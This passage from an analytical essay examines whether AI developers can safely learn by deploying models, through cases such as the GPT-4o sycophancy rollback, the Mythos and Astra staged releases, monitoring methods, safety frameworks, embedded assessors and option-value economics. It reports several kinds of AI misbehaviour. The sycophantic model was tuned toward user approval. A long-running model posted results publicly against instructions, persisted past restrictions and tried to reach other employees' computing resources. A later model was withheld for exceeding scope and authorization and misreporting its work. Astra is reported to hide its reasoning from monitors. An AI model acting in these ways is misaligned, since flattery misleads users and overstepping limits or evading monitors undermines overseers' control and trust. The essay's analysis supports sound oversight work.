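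The automated results generally looked good, and customers seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it and the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI released the new version based on the favorable results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

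OpenAI corrected the problem quickly once the update was out. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the staff watching early usage and feedback could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

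The problem came partly from how OpenAI had trained the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers, and it had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can press. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. User approval was therefore part of what OpenAI trained the model to win, and also its reason for releasing the update.

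A larger test would not have solved this problem, because the fault was common. Anyone who had read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test looking for sycophancy would probably have noticed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The episode shows that use can reveal what a developer failed to study, but OpenAI made the stronger claim that study could not have revealed it.

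People discovered the problem quickly partly because the flattery was crude. Users could see that the praise was absurd, and they complained in public. A model that agreed with users tactfully and only slightly too often might have raised its ratings for months without drawing complaints, and wider use would then have given OpenAI more of the same misleading data.

But OpenAI did learn something from use. It says people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone making a trivial choice, and only a record of real use could have shown OpenAI how many people were asking about such serious decisions.

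OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to its expert testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to announce even changes that seemed minor, because it had not announced this one. Most of these changes strengthen study before release, so learning from deployment may reasonably lead a developer to deploy less hastily.

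### A model that would not stop trying

In 2026, a limited number of OpenAI staff began, under monitoring, to use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it.

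In one case, OpenAI set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to report results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

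OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen it and used the idea. Six successive record entries cite the post, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The leak did little damage because it contained only a trick for training small models. If the model had posted a dangerous discovery, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

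OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because individually acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can halt the model and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards.

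A failure that short tests almost never show can be common in long sessions. Suppose a model takes a forbidden step once in every 10,000 actions. The step would occur at least once in about one in 200 tests of 50 actions, but in 39 per cent of sessions of 5,000 actions. The real problem was probably worse than this calculation suggests, because a persistent model that meets an obstacle tries again, so one forbidden step makes another more likely.

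OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that the experience supports iterative deployment. The first point is persuasive, but the example better supports a narrow trial than public release. The company learned all this from limited internal access, and one of the surprises, the speedrun post, occurred during an evaluation of the model's abilities. OpenAI also knew before the trial that the model would work for long periods and could have tested it over longer sessions. Its staff still deserve credit for noticing the failures and publishing them, since a company could have fixed the model without disclosing the embarrassing examples.

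### Replaying real use

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, the model tried for no good reason to connect to other employees' computing resources, but failed. An outside assessor might have rated this attempt as more severe.

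Replay is promising because a developer can give a new model the tasks that real people gave the old one and see how it behaves before anyone depends on it. The tests then have the length, clutter and conflicting instructions of real work. If the developer draws the tasks at random from a large record, the 3/n rule also becomes more informative, because the tests are a fairer sample of use. OpenAI's replay used only a small set of tasks, all chosen because something had already gone wrong, so it could show whether the safeguards stopped known failures but not how often new ones would appear.

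Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A model that behaved well only when a task looked artificial could pass any number of artificial tests. Real tasks would give it fewer clues, although reconstructions are imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that its replays did not fully reproduce the original environments, and that the model might not repeat the same action each time even if they had.

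The deeper limitation is that a replay contains only what people asked earlier models to do. Users of a much more capable model will ask for new things. Replay is therefore most reliable when successive models are similar, and OpenAI's general argument depends on the same condition.

### What monitoring can detect

Developers watch released models in several ways, and each one overlooks something different.

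| Method | How it works | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage classifiers | Software scores conversations against a list of harmful categories, then blocks them or sends them to staff | Known kinds of misuse, even among millions of conversations | Harms that nobody has put on the list |
| Privacy-preserving analysis | A model summarises conversations, leaves out personal details and groups similar ones; staff see only the larger groups | Common uses that the developer did not expect | Rare cases that never form a large enough group |
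| Threat reports | Investigators trace suspicious accounts, close them and publish how the operators worked | The methods of organised criminals and propagandists | Operators who were never caught, and the total amount of misuse |
| Incident reports | Users, staff or journalists describe a particular harm | Striking harms that somebody connects with the model | Harms that the victim never traces to it |

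Privacy protections can hide problems that arise in use. If staff can see only groups of at least 1,000 similar conversations, they will not see a pattern of 100 cases of bad medical advice. A developer could lower the minimum to 50, but then a group might include a few people from one small town whom a reader could identify.

Published reports also do not show how often harm occurs. Suppose a developer receives 20 reports of bad medical advice in March and 60 in April, after a newspaper has covered the problem. The model may have improved even so, because the article could have prompted people to report cases they would previously have ignored. Threat reports similarly cover only the operations that investigators found, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

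Monitoring works best when a developer uses these methods together. One patient's complaint about the two medicines could prompt the developer to build a classifier, search past conversations and find most of the other 99 cases. The developer would then know how common the failure was and which questions caused it, and could add those questions to its tests for the next model. None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the conversations to protect users' privacy.

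Even excellent monitoring of conversations misses what happens afterward. A man who follows a chatbot's wrong tax advice may be fined a year later, and he is unlikely to return to the chatbot to report it. When a pupil asks for an essay, the developer sees the request but not what the pupil failed to learn, and the teacher sees only the essay. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer may see the text passing through its servers without knowing that the company is using the model to decide which tenants to evict.

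Some harms are hard to see because they resemble things that happen anyway. Suppose 20 per cent of adults are lonely and a popular chatbot raises this to 21 per cent among its users. With 50 million users, that would be 500,000 more lonely people, but the developer could not tell from conversations which of the 10.5 million lonely users the chatbot had affected. It could discover the harm only by comparing users with similar people who did not use the chatbot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would need to follow more than 25,000 people in each group for as long as the harm took to develop.

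Such a comparison also requires a baseline, and AI developers could set theirs too late, as happened at Pinedale. If a company first measures its users' loneliness two years after launch, it cannot tell whether the chatbot made them lonely or attracted people who already were. A survey of the general population would not help much by then, because chatbots would also have affected many non-users, such as those whose friends now confide in chatbots instead of in them.

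Developers can avoid some of these problems by designing a release as an experiment. Before launching a chatbot that remembers its users, a company could survey 60,000 volunteers, give the new feature to a random half of them and survey everyone again after a year. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the right basic design, but it measured whether people liked the model, and a long trial would have to measure how the rest of their lives were going.

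## Whether monitoring changes what developers do

Even if a year-long trial showed that a company's chatbot makes people lonelier, the company would still have to decide what to do about a popular product. Land agencies sometimes kept granting exceptions after they saw a decline. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o shows that an AI developer can act within days when the fault is public and the repair is cheap. The staged releases of 2026 were a harder test of whether developers act on what they find, because each new stage also brought in customers and revenue.

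### Three staged releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It shared the model with selected partners, around 50 organisations according to Dataconomy (2026), so that they could make their software more secure before others gained access. Anthropic tied wider access to better safeguards rather than a set date. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*, reports that in June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model offline under an emergency export control directive that cited national security.

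On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that US officials had asked the company to begin the release of GPT-5.6 with a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later if the review went well. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Riley found it unclear what the vetting involved or how long it would last. OpenAI released the model that summer, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell which result, if any, had satisfied the officials.

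OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages under its own rules. It classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers who use the paid interface were to follow "in the coming days".

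OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced hacking functions more slowly, first to a group of testers and then, through a service called Daybreak Blue, to more people defending their own systems. At launch, it blocked tasks such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The delay in general access annoyed users, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

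These stages were better at limiting harm than at producing knowledge. If none of Anthropic's 50 or so partners misused Mythos, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 6 per cent of similar organisations would misuse it, and that estimate would not cover criminals. A release to vetted companies can reveal accidents and give defenders time, but it provides very little evidence of how much misuse to expect once anyone can buy the model. To learn that, a developer needs either hired attackers or a small, closely watched release to people it has not vetted. A gap of a few days between stages might expose a crude fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but it may be too short to reveal network break-ins, which companies can take months to notice.

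### Astra against the environmental tests

The NEPA Task Force set out what an agency needs before it can rely on adaptive management. The table applies seven of these requirements to Astra, based on what OpenAI and others had made public around the launch. OpenAI may have fuller unpublished plans, which would make some ratings too harsh.

| Requirement | Public evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Help defenders prevent attacks without helping attackers | Met |
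| Baseline | Hacking-test scores for Astra and its predecessor, but no figure for real attacks before release | Partly met |
| Measurable triggers | A capability threshold that requires stronger safeguards, but none for widening or withdrawing access | Partly met |
| Monitoring with money behind it | Monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, but no stated budget or minimum period | Partly met |
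| Prepared responses | Tested rollback and restriction of features, but no list of findings that would lead to them | Partly met |
| Public participation | Announcements, but no consultation | Absent |
| Outside enforcement | Government testing on undisclosed terms, and a state law that can fine breaches of OpenAI's own framework | Partly met |

OpenAI's capability threshold comes closest to a true trigger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches the High level to have, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development. OpenAI wrote this rule more than a year before Astra, and crossing the threshold required the company to act. But the threshold concerns what the model can do in tests, so a hundred successful attacks by Astra's customers would not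 change whether Astra had crossed it.

OpenAI announced an approximate date for admitting the paid interface's customers, rather than a trigger tied to test results. It could have promised, for example, to admit them only after 30 days in which hired attackers obtained a working exploit in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, and to remove them again if the rate rose above one in 200. A date suits customers and the sales department better. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees selling its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical revenue stream, so the company can calculate what each week of restricted access costs it.

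The rating for prepared responses rests on OpenAI's own answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said that within the previous 12 months it had successfully tested rapidly rolling back a full model, including models in internal use, and rapidly restricting particular functions. That is more preparation than many land agencies could show. By the Task Force's standard, OpenAI would also have to study these responses in advance, because withdrawing a model that hospitals use to guard their networks could itself do harm.

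Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (2026) reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading that reasoning.

Public participation is the clearest gap. The Task Force thought small adjustments might need no public notice, but major changes might need extensive public involvement. Opening a model with Critical capabilities to millions of customers seems like a major change. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to describe the process because he did not want to misstate its nuances.

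### A release that the evidence stopped

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in reporting its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that pushes past every obstacle and may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

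OpenAI's September decision to hold back a finished model that was better at something customers want is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will act on what it finds. The fault was familiar from the persistent model that staff had tried earlier in the year, and the tests OpenAI built from that trial probably influenced the decision. If so, the company monitored, learned and corrected without involving the public.

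The decision has less value as a precedent. OpenAI called its bar "extremely high" but gave no figure, so outsiders can't check by how much the model missed it or whether OpenAI will hold the next one to the same bar. The company was also under unusual pressure. Days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two federal agencies, and executives of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so withholding its successor probably cost less than withholding a flagship would have. The pauses that OpenAI ordered after its security incidents suggest the same willingness to stop, but leave the same doubt about how it would behave under less scrutiny.

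### Commitments that became looser

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports.

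Anthropic's reason was competition, and the argument is serious. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on, and the most capable model in the world is no safer than before. The careful developer also loses customers and the influence it could have used to improve everyone's practice.

But the condition will rarely hold. Epoch AI's figures show the leading model changing about every seven weeks, and few people would call a seven-week lead significant. If two developers are level and each has a policy of pausing only when ahead, both would train their next model even if they concluded it was unsafe. A promise of this kind protects the public only in the unusual case that one company is so far ahead that it would lose little by stopping.

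Adaptive management allows a manager to revise a goal. The biologist who learns from evidence about the stream that 300 cattle can graze safely from July should change the rule. Anthropic, however, changed its pledge because of what its rivals were doing, which is not evidence about whether the danger had shrunk.

The problem is wider than one company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, under the policy it later loosened, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

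Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto the decision. Several measured acceptable risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, they argue, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or retreating from its commitments.

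The scores deserve some caution. All six researchers did the study at SaferAI, whose earlier paper supplied the benchmark, so a low score partly measures how far a framework is from SaferAI's own ideal. The scores also cover companies' documents, not their conduct, which may be better or worse. The findings about wording are more reliable, because anyone can read the frameworks and check them.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its framework, which now gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI deals with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reasoning is defensible for a document about catastrophes, but it makes slow harms, which a developer has the most time to watch and correct, the least likely to have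 a threshold.

### What the embedded assessors can see and publish

If a company can set and move its own bar, outsiders need some way of seeing where the bar is. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and they divided the work as follows:

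- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers in training, testing or internal use.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

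*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the raw written reasoning of a few models and many records from past training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing and workspace. It keeps editorial control and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

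The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that exist only inside the company, although it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model cheats on its safety tests, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public while the model remained internal, when outside pressure could still affect the decision to release it.

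Apollo has different limits. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

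NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. An employee with a complaint about management would have good reason not to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

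OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has legitimate secrets to protect, including code that a rival or a hostile state would want. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is much harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The article objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. It also notes that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it considered less reliable than people.

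Mowshowitz makes the most relevant criticism on whether monitoring leads to correction, which is that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors can report that a model misbehaved or that a test was poor, but they have no mandate to trace a warning from the person who raised it to the executive who decided what to do. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, comes closest to such a check, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

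AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage has led since January 2026, has proposed a fuller model. Its founding document, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. With these levels, a reader could at least tell a six-week pilot from a thorough audit. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

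### Voluntary accords and legal duties

According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, which could matter a good deal to a developer that needs permission to launch.

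EU law places firmer duties on the companies. A developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risks can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code also requires them to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. The regulator therefore has a standard that the developer did not write, which was the deciding factor for the delta smelt.

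California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of internal use, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but these are a weak way to enforce correction. If a two-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion in business, as in the earlier example of the race, even ten maximum fines would total 1 per cent of that. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises to stop at a stated error rate can much more clearly violate its framework than one that says it "may consider" stopping. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

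OpenAI also has obligations to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who secured 20 concessions when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit everyone, when they make decisions about safety and security. This looks stronger than SB 53 because it governs the decision itself. But a director can sincerely believe that a fast release serves the mission, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court. California's pending lawsuit, which alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control, may show how much a state can do with its existing powers.

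### What a binding plan would contain

A binding plan would set the stages, triggers and responses before anyone outside the company used the model. The following plan is hypothetical and covers a model about as good at hacking as Astra.

| Stage | Who has access | Condition for moving on | Result that forces a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least 8 weeks | 50 vetted organisations | Hired attackers get a working exploit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | One confirmed break-in using the model | Suspend the account within a day and restart the 8 weeks |
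| 2, at least 12 weeks | 5,000 vetted businesses | The same rate, and no more than two confirmed break-ins | A third break-in, or a rate above 1 in 200 | Return to stage 1 within a day |
| 3 | All paying customers | None | Ten break-ins in a month, or a rate above 1 in 200 | Block hacking functions for everyone within a day |

These numbers are arbitrary. The developer would have to justify real ones publicly before release, while it still had few customers to disappoint. It would also record how many comparable attacks occurred before release and keep that count as the baseline for the life of the model. The Task Force wanted decision documents to include the cost of monitoring. A developer could go further and deposit the money in advance, as the gas companies at Pinedale had to.

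When a trigger depends on detected harm, a developer that detects less harm will trip it less often. One remedy is to have an assessor secretly stage 100 harmless imitation attacks and to count it as a breach if the developer's monitoring catches fewer than 90. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of attacks would fail this test about once in 100 tries, while one that catches 80 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer would then have a reason to pay for good monitoring even when it disliked the findings.

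Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic given so much technical uncertainty, and a threshold chosen in ignorance may well be wrong. The plan should therefore be open to revision. The developer could tighten a trigger at any time, but to loosen one it would have to publish its evidence and get an outside body's consent, and it could not ask while in breach. For unlisted harms, the plan could only require prompt reporting and a public decision within a fixed time. The thresholds could be public, but some details, such as the exact attacks used in testing, would have to stay secret.

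Environmental agencies can write such conditions into a permit or a lease, as the Task Force recommended, but frontier developers in the United States have no permit. The simplest substitute would be to amend SB 53 to require stages, triggers and responses in every framework, with fines in proportion to revenue. California could then enforce specific promises instead of vague ones. In Europe, the AI Office could ask for the same items under the code of practice.

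The hypothetical plan takes at least 20 weeks to reach ordinary customers. At the recent rate, the leading model would change nearly three times in that period. A developer that adopted the plan alone would lose much of its market to rivals that had not. Anthropic gave this argument for dropping its pledge, but it supports a common rule better than it supports having no rule.

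## When irreversible harm rules out learning by deploying

Every response in such a plan, from suspending one account to blocking a function for all customers, works only if the developer can still stop the harm after finding it. If criminals have copied a model's weights, the developer can't stop the harm they do with it, even with perfect monitoring. Economists studied this kind of problem in the 1970s, with forests as their main example. Their reasoning helps show when a decision-maker should learn before acting and when acting is the best way to learn.

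### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of environmental damage treated uncertain effects as if they were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain future value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if indifferent to risk, and he called this the irreversibility effect.

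The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a landowner who could clear her forest for farming. She knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. She can't restore the forest once she clears it, but if she waits a year, she can still clear it when she knows more. She should therefore compare clearing it now with waiting and then making the better choice, as well as with preserving it forever. Option value is what she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more.

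Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument formally. Let θ be what the planner does not yet know, and let B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) be the later benefits of preserving and of developing. A planner who will learn θ before choosing can expect E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}], the average of the better outcome for each possible θ. A planner who must choose before learning θ can expect only max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}, the higher of the two average benefits. The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, "including the present author", had used the second.

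Option value is zero if waiting will teach the planner nothing, and even a positive option value can be too small to outweigh what she loses by waiting. Option value may also matter less than more ordinary uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests that found uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By analogy, an AI developer may learn more from a better estimate of how bad a harm would be than from a more precise calculation of the value of waiting.

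### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has a new system that would give society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system is harmful. A harmful system would still give a benefit of 10 in the first period, but if people were still using it in the second, it would do 250 of harm instead. The table compares five plans.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected value |
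|---|---|---|---|
| Release irreversibly now | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 250 = −16 | −6 |
| Wait, and a study settles the question | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and the study reveals nothing | 0 | 0, since release would be worth −16 | 0 |
| Release to 5 per cent of users in a pilot that the developer can withdraw and that always reveals the harm | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Run the same pilot without being able to withdraw it | 0.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 250 = −16 | −15.5 |

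Given what is known now, the best choice is never to release the system, and that choice is worth 0. The study raises the value to 9, so the option value is 9. The pilot that can be withdrawn is worth slightly more because it also earns something in the first period.

The irreversible pilot is worse than releasing the system to everyone at once because it carries the same risk, earns one-twentieth of the first-period benefit, and produces information that nobody can use. This assumes that a small release can cause the full damage, as it could if one tester leaked the weights. If the damage stayed in proportion to the number of users, the pilot would risk a loss of 12.5 instead of 250, and the plan would be worth 8.25. A developer planning a trial therefore needs to know whether a small release could cause large-scale harm, as well as whether the system can be withdrawn.

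The same numbers can also support iterative deployment. If the developer could withdraw a full release without loss, and use always revealed the harm by the end of the first period, releasing to everyone now would be worth 19, more than any of the five plans and twice as much as the pilot. Waiting would then give up 10 to learn something the developer could have learned with less loss by releasing.

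### How good a pilot has to be

Real pilots sometimes miss harm. Suppose the developer can withdraw the pilot, but the pilot detects harm only with probability d. If it detects none, the developer releases the system to everyone for the second period. On average, that release gains 9 from the cases in which the system is harmless and loses 25 × (1 − d) from the harmful cases that the pilot missed. The gain exceeds the loss only if d is more than 64 per cent.

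The larger the possible harm, the more reliably a pilot must detect it. If the loss would be 90 or less, the developer could release the system without a pilot. A loss of 1,000 would require the pilot to detect the harm 91 per cent of the time, and a loss of 10,000 would require 99.1 per cent. Very large harms therefore rule out relying on a pilot, even a safe one, because no trial is likely to be that sensitive to a harm nobody has seen before.

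Even a 64 per cent chance of detecting a harm can be hard to achieve. If a pilot covers 500,000 conversations, the developer should expect five cases of the bad medical advice that appeared once in 100,000 conversations. If staff have a one-in-ten chance of recognising each case, they have only about a 39 per cent chance of noticing at least one. To reach 64 per cent, they need slightly more than a one-in-five chance of recognising each case. A one-year pilot would miss a harm that takes three years to appear, however alert the staff were.

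The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent chance of harm. If the chance were 3 per cent, releasing irreversibly now would be worth 12.2, more than the 9.7 from waiting for a conclusive study. The better choice changes at 4 per cent. Two experts who put the chance at 3 per cent and 10 per cent would therefore give opposite advice, and for a new kind of AI system, nobody has the records to tell which of them is right. The OECD calls the extreme case, in which nobody knows the probabilities, "pure uncertainty", and notes that waiting may still help if it reveals them.

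### What delay costs

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of climate change, some people argue that governments should postpone emissions controls until the science improves, because money spent on controls can't be recovered. But the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too, so a planner has to count both the spending and the warming.

In the invented example, suppose that holding the system back for the first period also loses lives it would have saved. If the study would settle the question, immediate release becomes the better choice only when society values those losses at more than 15. If the study would reveal nothing, the threshold falls to 6. People who ask for delay therefore need to explain what they expect to learn from it. Further study is a reason to wait only if some result could change the decision.

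A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay can eliminate an option entirely. A company that spends two years assessing a tool for finding software flaws may finish after attackers have acquired a similar one. Withholding a system also protects fewer people if a rival is about to publish an equivalent, as OpenAI argued after several groups had replicated GPT-2.

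Another objection is that some information comes only from use. Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but not how a town changes when half its teenagers confide in one. In that case the realistic study is the one in the third row of the table, where waiting is worth 0 and a pilot that can be withdrawn would be worth 9.5. The objection is sound, but it supports the pilot, not a full release. It also doesn't support a pilot when the first few users could make a harm irreversible. If only use could reveal such a harm, the situation is more dangerous, because the developer would find out too late.

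### When there is no safe choice

Holly Doremus, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2007 that precaution and learning often lead to the same choice. She wrote that where decisions are repeated or related and "there is no 'safe' choice", both are reasons to take small steps that emphasise learning (quoted in Ruhl and Fischman 2010). She preferred the phrase "learning while doing" to "adaptive management".

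Doremus's argument depends on there being no safe choice. Her later paper, *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, distinguishes two situations. When a manager must decide whether to permit a new source of damage, doing nothing may be good for conservation. When existing conditions are already doing the damage, as when dams are killing a river's fish, doing nothing is also harmful, so the manager might as well try something and watch the result. Releasing a powerful AI system usually looks more like permitting a new source of damage. It looks more like the dammed river when the system could fix something that is already hurting people, such as insecure software in hospitals.

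Doremus sets three conditions for adaptive management. The manager must lack information that matters to the decision, must have a realistic prospect of obtaining it soon enough to use, and must be able to adjust the decision afterwards. She thinks people neglect the second condition. Scientists believe that it will take at least nine years to see how changes in farming affect water quality in Chesapeake Bay, and it could take decades in the Gulf of Mexico, which receives water from a much larger area. Engineers released experimental floods from the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, and the number of humpback chub, a native fish, rose somewhat. But so much else had changed that managers couldn't be confident that the floods were the cause.

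AI developers face the same difficulty with slow effects such as loneliness. A developer that proposes to learn about them by deploying its product should be able to say when it expects an answer and what the product will have done by then.

The third condition is less strict than it seems. Doremus notes that some decisions, such as a permit to fill a wetland, can't be reversed, but officials make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so the results of one permit can improve the next. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, but it can learn from what people do with the model before publishing the next one. This is reasonable if society can bear the worst result of the first decision. If an early release could cause a disaster, the harm would far outweigh what the developer learned.

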